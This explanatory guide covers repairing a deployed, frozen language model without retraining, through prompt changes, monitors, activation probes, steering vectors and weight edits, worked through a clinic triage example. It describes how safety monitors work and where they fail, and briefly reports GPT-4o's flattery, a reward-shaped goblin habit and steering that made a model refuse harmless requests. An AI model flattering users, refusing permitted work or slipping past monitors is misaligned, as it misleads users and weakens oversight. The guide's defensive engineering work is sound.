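# Repairing a deployed AI model without retraining it

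## Frozen models and the places where a repair can attach

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. If the finished model has a fault, such as missing emergencies in patients' messages, the usual remedy is to train it further on better examples. The people accountable for the fault often cannot retrain the model, so for them it is frozen. They can still change the input text, check the output, or intervene in the computation between the two. If they have a copy of the weights, they can also alter a few of them by direct calculation. A repair is any such change, to the frozen model or the system around it, made to remove a fault without retraining.

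### Why a model may be frozen

Many organisations rent their model, sending text to the provider's computers through an API (application programming interface) and getting text back. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sorts investigations of AI failures by what the investigator can reach, says such a customer has its own logs, its prompts and a record of what the system did, but neither the weights nor the training data. Some providers sell fine-tuning, a short further round of training on the customer's examples, but they can withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the company's self-serve fine-tuning could no longer start using it from 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their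 base models.

People who download a model with open weights usually don't get its training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out in a discussion of AI audits, so they cannot repeat the original training with the fault removed. They can still fine-tune the model on new data, but this takes a lot of computing power and can make the model lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Even methods that train only a small number of parameters need a training pipeline and someone to tune it (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, *From Weights to Activations*, 2026), and a hospital's IT department may have neither.

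Regulation can keep a model frozen even when its owner has the data and machines to retrain it. In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device must generally file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, according to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA makes an exception for changes that the manufacturer described in advance in a plan the agency has authorised. Under both the 2024 guidance and its August 2025 version, the plan should cover the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Certification is therefore a reason to avoid retraining, but the rule depends on how a change affects the device, so a steering vector or an edited weight could also trigger it.

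How this will work for language models is unsettled. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked, among other things, how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to foundation models from other companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Accounts differ on whether medical devices that use generative AI exist yet. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes an FDA-cleared diabetes app in which a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm computes the insulin dose, but MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

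Sometimes a developer can retrain a model but needs a fix sooner, as OpenAI did in spring 2025 after an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it "overly flattering or agreeable", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, according to a company statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison, who had written about the prompt change days before (Willison, 2025). Restoring an earlier version works only if that version lacks the fault.

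### One request through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which all use the same few steps. Suppose a clinic uses Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer messages. A parent writes that a two-year-old has swallowed some of a grandparent's heart tablets and seems sleepy, and the model suggests an appointment the next day.

Software first cuts the message into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of 3,584 numbers, for each. These vectors then pass through 28 layers. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write the whole path in three lines:

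- *A*₁ = *E*(*X*): the embedding step *E* turns the tokens *X* into vectors.
- *A*ₗ = *B*ₗ(*A*ₗ₋₁): each later block *B*ₗ transforms the output of the block before it.
- output = *R*(*A*_L): a readout step *R* turns the last block's vectors into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Each block applies attention and then a feed-forward network. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the vector at "tablets" can come to reflect "two-year-old". The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a simple function damps some of them, and a second matrix compresses the result to the original length. Both steps add their results to the vector they receive rather than replacing it. Every layer therefore reads and adds to the same running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual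 stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Qwen produces about 100,000 of them for every token, counting only those the layers pass on.

At the end, the software turns the scores at the last position into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Producing the reply about tomorrow's appointment takes several dozen rounds.

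A monitor attaches outside the model and needs no access to its internals. It is a separate classifier or model that reads the parent's message, the reply or both, and can trigger an action such as withholding the reply.

A probe is a small classifier attached to the residual stream, usually at one layer. It takes the activations there and returns a score, such as how likely the message is to describe an emergency. Training the probe requires labelled examples but does not change the language model's weights.

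A steering vector attaches at the same place and changes the activations there. The operator picks a direction in activation space, often by comparing activations from contrasting examples, and adds it to the residual stream during generation. Beaglehole and colleagues write the steered activation at a given layer and token as *A* + ε*c*, where *A* is the original activation, *c* is the steering vector and ε is the steering strength. Every later layer then works from the altered activation.

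A rank-one edit changes the model's weights directly, typically in the second feed-forward matrix of one layer. The operator adds the outer product of two vectors to that matrix. One vector selects the internal pattern to respond to, and the other sets what the matrix then writes into the residual stream. The purpose is usually to alter one stored association, such as the link between a drug and its maximum dose. Although the edit changes weights, as retraining does, it counts as a repair here because it needs no training run. The operator calculates the change in a single step, which may include a brief search for one of the two vectors.

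Steering can be turned into editing by building the steering vector into the model's parameters. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert steering vectors into rank-one edits of individual model components without training. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) proposes writing the vector into the model's bias parameters, the constants that a layer already adds to its output. Neither method requires changes to the software that serves the model.

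### Detecting a fault and correcting it

A probe returns a number, which repairs nothing unless the system acts on it. The same is true of a monitor that only writes to a log. If a high score triggers no action, the parent still reads that an appointment tomorrow will do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how, for Google's models, the system runs a mitigation when the score exceeds a threshold, instead of continuing to generate. For the clinic, that might mean passing the message to a nurse. Another option is gated steering, in which the system adds a steering vector only when the activations meet a set condition.

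The alarm also has to come early enough for the action to matter. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that a monitor which scores each token can do well on pooled figures by firing after the failure is visible. An alarm at that point is early enough for a system that holds every reply until it is complete, but too late for one that shows the text as the model writes it.

Judging a detector requires both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose a probe scores four faulty replies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five sound ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If it flags every reply that scores above 0.5, it catches three of the four faulty replies, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

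Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a single figure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores above a randomly chosen sound one. The nine replies make 20 pairs of one faulty and one sound reply, and the faulty reply scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

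AUROC is convenient but does not show how a detector performs at low false-alarm rates, as *Detection Is Not Early Warning* notes. A classifier that ranks 1% of the sound cases above every faulty case and the other 99% below every faulty case has an AUROC of 0.99, yet it detects nothing at any false-alarm rate under 1%. A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare the fault is. Among 200 real patient messages in one clinical dataset, only 12 described a hazard. A probe with the first example's 75% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate would catch 9 of those and raise about 38 false alarms.

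That dataset comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which measured detection and correction on the same model and cases. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was given 400 short patient cases, 144 of them hazardous, and its replies flagged 65 of the hazardous ones (45%). A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. When the activations were steered to correct the replies, the best steering vector for this model fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught, so the total flagged rose from 65 to 80.

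The paper describes the distance between 98% and 45% as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it does. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is an AUROC and the second a detection rate. The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems, because a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that could only tell invented text from real text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Neither point makes steering look more effective. The activations contained information that a probe could read easily, but pushing on those activations left three quarters of the errors in place.

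### What each level of access allows

The common labels for access are used inconsistently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), grey-box access can include viewing the activations, while in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* it excludes all of the model's internals. The table therefore classifies access by what the operator can reach, and each row adds to the options in the rows above it.

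| What the operator can reach | Repairs this adds | Cost at run time | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and text out, as through an API | Changed prompt; monitor | Extra tokens to process; for a monitor built on a language model, further model calls | Delete the added text; switch the monitor off |
| Activations, to read | Probe with an action attached | Very small for the probe; the action may cost more | Disconnect the probe |
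| Activations, to read and change | Steering vector; gated steering | Around 1% or less in small tests | Set the steering strength to zero |
| Weights, to read and change | Rank-one edit; steering vector written into the biases | None for a rank-one edit, next to none for a bias | Restore a saved copy of the weights |

The gap between monitors and probes is the widest in the table. A language model used as a monitor has to process the text again. The language-model classifiers in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) needed one call for each chunk of a conversation, whereas the probes scored tokens as they arrived, using activations the deployed model had already computed. The Gemini study estimates that its probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that language-model classifiers need.

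Steering also adds little time or computation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) timed Llama-3.3-70B at 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering. Three steering methods came within about 1% of that, and one was faster than no steering, so the differences were measurement noise. The test handled one request at a time, unlike a busy service. For gated steering, *Dr. No* (2026) measured 1.0% more time and 0.5 GiB more memory on ten questions to a model that reads images and text. A longer prompt adds more computation than a vector does. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) estimates that 100 extra tokens of instructions add 0.41% to the computation for each generated token in Llama 2 7B, and far more to the first reading of a short request. A vector adds less than 0.0001%.

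Given these figures, whether someone can steer a model depends more on their access to it than on the running cost. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which an API customer who sees only text doesn't have. Someone who runs an open-weight model does, and tools for steering are becoming common. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that saves activations for probes and lets the operator set the steering vector and its strength for each request.

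### Reliability, side effects and durability

Ostermann and colleagues list eight criteria for comparing ways of adapting a model, including data efficiency, ease of use and reversibility. Someone trying to remove a fault has three questions to answer first.

The basic measure of reliability for a repair that changes outputs is its correction rate, the share of faulty outputs it corrects. For a monitor or probe, it is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate staff can tolerate, together with how often the action taken after an alarm succeeds.

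A side effect is any change in behaviour that the repair was not meant to make. The disruption rate, the share of previously right outputs that the repair makes wrong, measures side effects within the task itself. It should be read alongside the number of outputs that were right before the repair. If a model is wrong about half the time, a repair with a correction rate of 24% and a disruption rate of 6% fixes about four times as many outputs as it breaks. If the model is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the same rates fix 24 outputs and break 54. Side effects outside the task, such as changes in tone or in answers in another language, need separate tests. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as highly specific, meaning it has little effect on other behaviour, but they also warn that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering one can change others.

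Durability is whether a repair keeps working when inputs, software or model versions change. For example, OpenAI is scheduled to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, so a customer who tuned a prompt around a fault in the old model will have to retest it on the new one. Probes and steering vectors depend on a particular set of weights. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* mentions the risk that later fine-tuning could shift the activations so far that a probe no longer detects a harmful state. Edits can also weaken one another. In sequential editing, which makes many weight edits to the same model one after another, the first edit may no longer work after the hundredth.

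## Defining the fault and trying simple repairs first

Comparing repairs requires a list of faulty cases to measure the correction rate and a list of sound cases to measure the disruption rate. An incident report usually describes only one bad exchange, so someone has to build both lists from it first.

### From an incident report to test cases

The model may not be at fault. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse, and some found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the forgetfulness to a bug in the surrounding software. The software was supposed to delete a session's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it kept doing so on every later turn. Two other changes made answers worse in those months, and Anthropic's own tests at first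 reproduced none of the problems. A useful incident record therefore contains everything needed to rerun the request: the exact input, the model version, the system prompt, any documents the software added and the sampling settings.

One rerun isn't enough, because a model that draws its tokens at random can answer the same message well one time and badly the next. A system that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

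Once the fault recurs, the team can write it down in four parts. For the parent whose two-year-old swallowed heart tablets, they might be:

- **Triggering inputs:** messages reporting that a small child has swallowed someone else's medicine, in any wording.
- **Wrong output:** a reply that suggests waiting, such as an appointment tomorrow.
- **Right output:** a reply that tells the parent to get emergency help now.
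- **Near neighbours that must not change:** a question about storing the same tablets out of a child's reach, or one from the grandparent about a repeat prescription.

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether a reply passes.

The test cases have to be ones that the model being repaired gets wrong. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) put 15,314 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, and a classifier judged only about 5% of the replies to be both unsafe and a real answer. They kept the 50 clearest failures for each model. Of the 309 different requests behind those failures, 241 appeared on only one model's list. A test case taken from another model's failures may therefore be one that this model already handles correctly.

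For each failure, they also generated 19 variants with the same harmful intent, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the original request and five reused its alarming words. Testing on these neighbours revealed damage that a general test missed. With one form of gated steering, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.07 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the share of harmless neighbours it did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

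The rule for marking replies right or wrong also needs checking. Basu and colleagues searched Qwen's replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", so their software missed replies that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined rule raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, or from 65 hazards to 105, so about half of the 79 apparent misses were marking errors. The researchers argue that these errors don't bias the measured effect of steering, because they used the same rule to mark steered and unsteered replies. That holds only if steering doesn't change the phrasing, since a vector that only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" would have counted as a correction.

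### Four kinds of fault

The type of fault narrows the choice of repair.

| Fault | Example | How to recognise it | Repairs to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated fact | An old maximum dose for a drug | The same wrong answer however the question is worded | Reference text; rank-one edit |
| General tendency | Replies that reassure patients too readily | Appears across unrelated subjects | Changed system prompt; steering vector |
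| Rare unacceptable output | Instructions for misusing a drug | Infrequent, but one case can do serious harm | Monitor or probe that blocks the reply; restricted feature |
| Case represented correctly but answered wrongly | A missed emergency | A probe flags cases that the replies miss | Probe with an action; gated steering |

A rank-one edit alters a single association, so it suits a wrong fact but not a tendency such as flattery, which has no single association behind it. A steering vector can shift a tendency, but it is a poor first choice for an output that occurs once in 100,000 replies, because it would also act on the other 99,999. For an output that rare, a monitor can withhold the replies it flags and leave the rest unchanged.

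To identify the last type, the team needs access to the activations so it can check whether a probe flags new cases that the model answers wrongly. If the probe does, acting on its score is a safer first attempt than steering, because the model may not use the information the probe detects when it writes the reply. An API customer can't run this check and has to choose a repair based on the outputs.

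One incident can also belong to two types. When a model agrees with a patient who wants to stop taking insulin, its response is both an instance of a tendency to agree too much and a rare unacceptable output. Changing the prompt might reduce the tendency while a monitor checks for the dangerous cases.

### The test kit

The kit needs faulty cases that nobody used to build the repair. A random split can put rewordings of the same incident on both sides, and a repair fitted to one wording will probably work on the others. All versions of an incident should therefore go on the same side.

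It also needs cases that the model answered correctly before the repair. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a correct answer that a model update breaks, and their negative flip rate is the same measure as the disruption rate. They studied five updates within model families, and each broke at least 8% of the old version's correct solutions to a set of programming problems.

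A single accuracy figure can hide such losses because gains offset them. *GlitchPatch* (2026), which replaces tokens that a frozen model handles badly with other tokens, therefore counts gains and losses separately. In a check on surrounding normal text, it found at most 3 gains and 3 losses in 500 examples.

Ordinary traffic, a random sample of recent requests, shows how common the fault is and what else has changed. Most of these requests have no agreed right answer, so the team compares the repaired model with the unrepaired one. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate this comparison:

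1. They group prompts by subject and collect replies from both versions to the same prompts.
2. A language model reads some of the pairs in each group and proposes a difference in plain words.
3. A second model reads replies to prompts held back from that step, without being told which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the proposed difference.
4. A difference counts only if these scores separate the two versions, after a statistical correction for testing many differences.

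In a test of the method, one version of a model had a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, the method correctly described the persona from at least one group of prompts unrelated to that persona.

Test results are easier to interpret by group. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues that one failed case doesn't prove that a system has got worse, and that testers can't tell from an overall score where it has. It divides a test suite into groups of related cases on which the system performs consistently. A clinic might group its test cases into pregnancy, children's medicines and repeat prescriptions, and reject a repair that makes results clearly worse in any group.

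The kit also needs three controls. The first is to run the unrepaired model twice on every case, because the number of answers that differ between the two runs shows how much of any change is chance. The second is a random change of the same size as the repair, which shows whether the direction of an internal repair matters. Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named medical concepts that an operator can overwrite. Switching off the concepts most associated with each hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards and broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and broke 29. Without that comparison, the method's 20% correction rate would have looked like evidence that it had found the right concepts. The third control is a changed instruction, since a vector or edit that does no better than a sentence in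 the prompt isn't worth maintaining.

The team should then keep the kit. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model version, prompt or retrieval method changes, or the documents being retrieved change substantially.

### When a repair pays

Suppose a fault affects 0.5% of 100,000 requests, and a repair has a correction rate of 80% and a disruption rate of 1%. The repair corrects 400 of the 500 faulty answers but breaks 995 of the 99,500 sound ones. The number of wrong answers more than doubles, from 500 to 1,095. The repair can still be worthwhile, but only if a fault does more than about 2.5 times (995 ÷ 400) as much harm as a disruption.

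In general, let *N* be the number of requests, *p* the share that are faulty, *c* the correction rate and *d* the disruption rate. Let *F* be the average cost of a fault and *D* that of a disruption. The repair saves *N* × *p* × *c* × *F* and costs *N* × (1 − *p*) × *d* × *D*. Setting the saving above the cost and cancelling *N* gives the break-even condition:

*F* / *D* > *d*(1 − *p*) / (*c* × *p*)

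For rare faults, the required ratio is almost inversely proportional to *p*. If the fault affected 0.05% of requests instead of 0.5%, each occurrence would have to be 25 times as harmful as a disruption.

The result changes if the team applies the repair only to requests that a classifier flags. With a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the classifier would send 375 faulty and 19,900 sound requests to the repair. At the same correction and disruption rates, the repair would correct 300 answers and break 199, so it would be worthwhile even if a fault did slightly less harm than a disruption. However, the sound requests that a classifier flags tend to resemble faulty ones, and the *PatchBench* results suggest that a repair can do much more damage on such requests. The team should therefore measure the disruption rate on flagged requests instead of assuming it stays at 1%.

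The disruption rate also needs a larger sample than the correction rate. Suppose the 80% came from 50 faulty cases and the 1% from 300 sound ones, 3 of which broke. The 95% confidence interval for the correction rate is 67% to 89%, which puts the break-even ratio between 2.2 and 3.0. The interval for the disruption rate is 0.3% to 2.9%, which puts the ratio between about 0.8 and 7. With 30 breaks in 3,000 sound cases, that range narrows to 1.7 to 3.5.

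The harm from a disruption is harder to estimate than how often disruptions occur. At the clinic, one disruption might send a healthy child to hospital while another hides a different emergency, and an average would not accurately describe the harm in either case. An alternative is to limit the damage directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) draws on earlier work that requires the negative flip rate to stay at zero or below a set constant, and applies the idea to a model that learns when to decline to answer. A clinic could likewise rule out any repair that breaks a single known emergency case, then use the cost formula to choose among the rest.

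### Changing the system prompt

Changing the system prompt is usually the quickest way to repair a tendency, and it was OpenAI's first response to GPT-4o's flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and changed the prompt two days later to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". It then rolled back the update over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

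OpenAI published no figure for how much flattery the new prompt removed. Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The company has since said it will add one that does. As a longer-term remedy, it also planned to refine its training methods and system prompts to discourage flattery.

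In 2026, OpenAI used a prompt to repair a fault in GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors and traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had favoured such words. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. OpenAI added an instruction that, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, bans mentions of goblins, as well as pigeons and all other animals, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". A request from a developer building software for a pet shop would be a near neighbour, because the model has to judge correctly that animals are relevant. OpenAI published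 a command that removes the instruction but gave no correction or disruption rate.

Anthropic measured a side effect of a similar repair, but only after release. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on 16 April 2026 the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. It withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's prompt separately on each model and to give model-specific instructions only to the model that needs them.

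### Supplying reference text

To correct a wrong or outdated fact, the software can add the correct text to the prompt. This works only if the model follows the text when it conflicts with what it learned in training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) asked models to write from supplied facts, some of them deliberately false. On a five-point scale, replies based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. When a different model judged the replies, the gap was three to four times as large, which is still small.

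*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a model that reads an outdated passage often repeats the old fact even when the correction is in the same context. A hospital that changes a maximum dose should therefore remove the old guideline from its document store as well as add the new one.

Changing how software finds documents can also break answers. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with each of three newer search models and examined questions for which the new search no longer found a relevant passage. Between 15% and 21% of the answers to these questions went from right to wrong, compared with 1% to 7% in control samples of the same size. Most of the others had been wrong already. Of the 79 answers that had originally been right across the three replacements, 76 became wrong. The disruption rate for this kind of repair therefore depends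 heavily on whether the new search still finds the passages that the old answers relied on.

### Restricting a feature or restoring an earlier version

If a fault is concentrated in one feature, withdrawing that feature may remove most of it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, because the habit had spread beyond it during training. The clinic could restrict its model by using software to send every message about a child swallowing medicine straight to a nurse. This would take up the nurse's time and lose any good answers the model would have given, and messages the software failed to recognise would still reach the model.

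Restoring an earlier version removes a fault that came with an update, but it also removes the update's improvements. The GPT-4o update, for example, included work on memory and fresher data. Before restoring the old version, a team should run it through the test kit to measure the rollback's disruption rate, which is the share of the new version's right answers that the old version gets wrong.

A team that can run both versions can use each for different requests. Sheng and Lu tested a selective fallback that sends a request to the old version when certain signals suggest that the new one will get it wrong. The best signal depended on the task. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often in harder mathematics and programming. Computing these signals requires access to the models' internals, but an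 API customer can still send whole categories of requests to the old version for as long as the provider offers it.

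## Monitors that read inputs and outputs

A monitor acts only on the requests or replies it flags, while restricting a feature or restoring an old version affects a whole category of requests.

### Writing the policy and labelling examples

The team first writes a policy that a person or program can use to decide which texts should raise an alarm. Anthropic has published the policy for the cybersecurity monitor on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It divides activities into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as penetration testing, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. The monitor should block the first two groups and allow much of the third and all of the fourth. A separate list gives subjects outside the monitor's scope, such as cheating in games.

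A policy for the clinic might look like this:

| Group | Example | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fault | A child has swallowed heart tablets; the reply suggests an appointment tomorrow | Always |
| Probable fault | A child may have swallowed one tablet; the reply asks questions but doesn't mention urgent help | Yes |
| Doubtful | A child has taken two vitamin tablets instead of one; the reply suggests asking a pharmacist | Only if staff accept the extra alarms |
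| Sound | A parent asks where to keep the tablets; the reply suggests a locked cupboard | Never |
| Out of scope | An adult has taken an overdose | Leave to another monitor |

The "sound" row needs as much detail as the first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of permitted content essential for limiting wrongful refusals. Its policy on chemical weapons, called a constitution, also lists harmless subjects such as common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.

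A few dozen real failures are enough to test a monitor but too few to train one. Anthropic's team therefore generated most of its examples:

1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests for every category in the policy, and then replies to them.
2. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would have carried the wrong label.
3. Software translated and paraphrased the remaining examples to add variety.
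4. The team mixed in ordinary harmless text.

The clinic could do the same, but it should use one method to produce both its faulty and its sound examples. Otherwise the classifier may learn to distinguish the two sources rather than faulty examples from sound ones. Basu and colleagues' hazard cases carry this risk too.

Requests and replies need separate labels, because a dangerous request can receive a good reply. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* divides each conversation into chunks and labels them one by one. A chunk stays unlabelled if the labelling model is unsure of answers that could change the verdict.

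### A prompted model or a trained classifier

The quickest monitor to set up is a general language model with the policy in its prompt. It needs no training data, and staff can change the policy in minutes. A smaller model fine-tuned on the labelled examples takes longer to set up but usually costs less per request.

Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers, built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, caught more harmful requests than three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers also refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, compared with 93.1% for a trained probe. The harmless conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the false-alarm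 rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower.

A team can start with a prompted model and have clinicians correct its verdicts. The corrected verdicts then become training data for a classifier.

### Checking the input, the finished reply or the stream

| What the monitor reads | Delay for the user | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | One check, which can overlap with the start of the reply | Grows with the length of the conversation | Can't tell whether the reply is wrong |
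| Finished reply only | The whole reply, plus the check | Usually low, since replies tend to be shorter than inputs | The user sees nothing until the end |
| Reply as it streams | Very little | Similar to a finished reply if the classifier reuses its earlier work | Faulty text may appear before the alarm |
| Input and reply together | Depends on whether the reply streams | Highest | Needs a capable classifier for both parts |

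Checking inputs can take up most of the compute a monitor uses. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens per exchange. If one classifier reads the inputs and another reads the outputs, about 97% of the tokens they check are input tokens.

The main drawback of checking a reply only after it is finished is the delay. At the 61 milliseconds per token measured for Llama-3.3-70B, a 600-token reply takes about 37 seconds to generate, and the user sees none of it until the check is complete.

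A streaming classifier predicts from the text so far whether the full reply will be harmful. When its score crosses a threshold, the software stops the reply, sometimes too late. In a test of 10,000 replies to harmful requests, Sharma and colleagues found that 117 had revealed harmful information by the time the classifier stopped them. During an earlier trial, a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

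Streaming therefore suits faults that take several paragraphs to do harm, such as detailed instructions for making a weapon. The clinic should instead hold each reply until the check is complete, because "an appointment tomorrow will be fine" does its harm in one sentence.

The monitor also needs to check the message and the reply together, because advice to book an appointment for tomorrow is good for a mild rash but not for an emergency. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate input and output checks with one classifier that reads the reply in the context of the request. This took about 50% more compute, because a larger model now read the replies.

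### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

Test sets contain far more faulty cases than real traffic does, so the team should set the threshold using ordinary requests. It can do this with a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores live traffic but triggers no action.

Suppose the team will accept false alarms on 0.1% of requests. It scores 50,000 ordinary requests and puts the threshold just below the 50th highest score. Someone should read the 50 flagged exchanges, because a few may be real faults. With 50 alarms, the true alarm rate probably lies between 0.07% and 0.13%. A sample of 1,000 requests would produce about one alarm, too few for a useful estimate.

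Public data is only a rough guide for setting a monitor's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the separate checks flagged 0.073% and the combined check flagged 0.038%.

When harmful requests are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of its roughly 5,095 alarms, or 1.9%, would be correct.

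In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is:

*p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

Raising the detection rate to 100% barely changes the share of alarms that are right, which becomes 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% raises that share to 16%. The fault's frequency matters even more. In the earlier sample of 200 real patient messages, 6% described a hazard. At that rate, 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

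The team also has to decide whether to measure the false-alarm rate per message or per conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 9.5% of harmless 20-message conversations.

### Choosing the action after an alarm

In the example where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor raises about 53 false alarms for every true one. The response to an alarm therefore has to be something that users with harmless requests can tolerate.

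Blocking the reply is the simplest option and suits text that nobody should receive, such as instructions for misusing a drug. It doesn't help the parent much, because they still need to know what to do.

Regenerating the reply works when the fault is partly random. A model that misunderstands a type of message will probably misunderstand it again, so the monitor has to check the new reply too, and the software has to limit the number of attempts.

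A fixed answer is safer for the clinic. Clinicians can write a short message in advance that tells the parent to get emergency help now. If the alarm is right, the parent gets the correct advice immediately, and a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary call.

Sending the exchange to a person gives the best chance of a correct answer to an unusual case, but it takes time. At two minutes each, 5,095 alarms would take 170 hours to review, and a nurse who finds one real emergency in 54 cases may start to skim. The clinic could send the fixed answer at once and have a nurse follow up.

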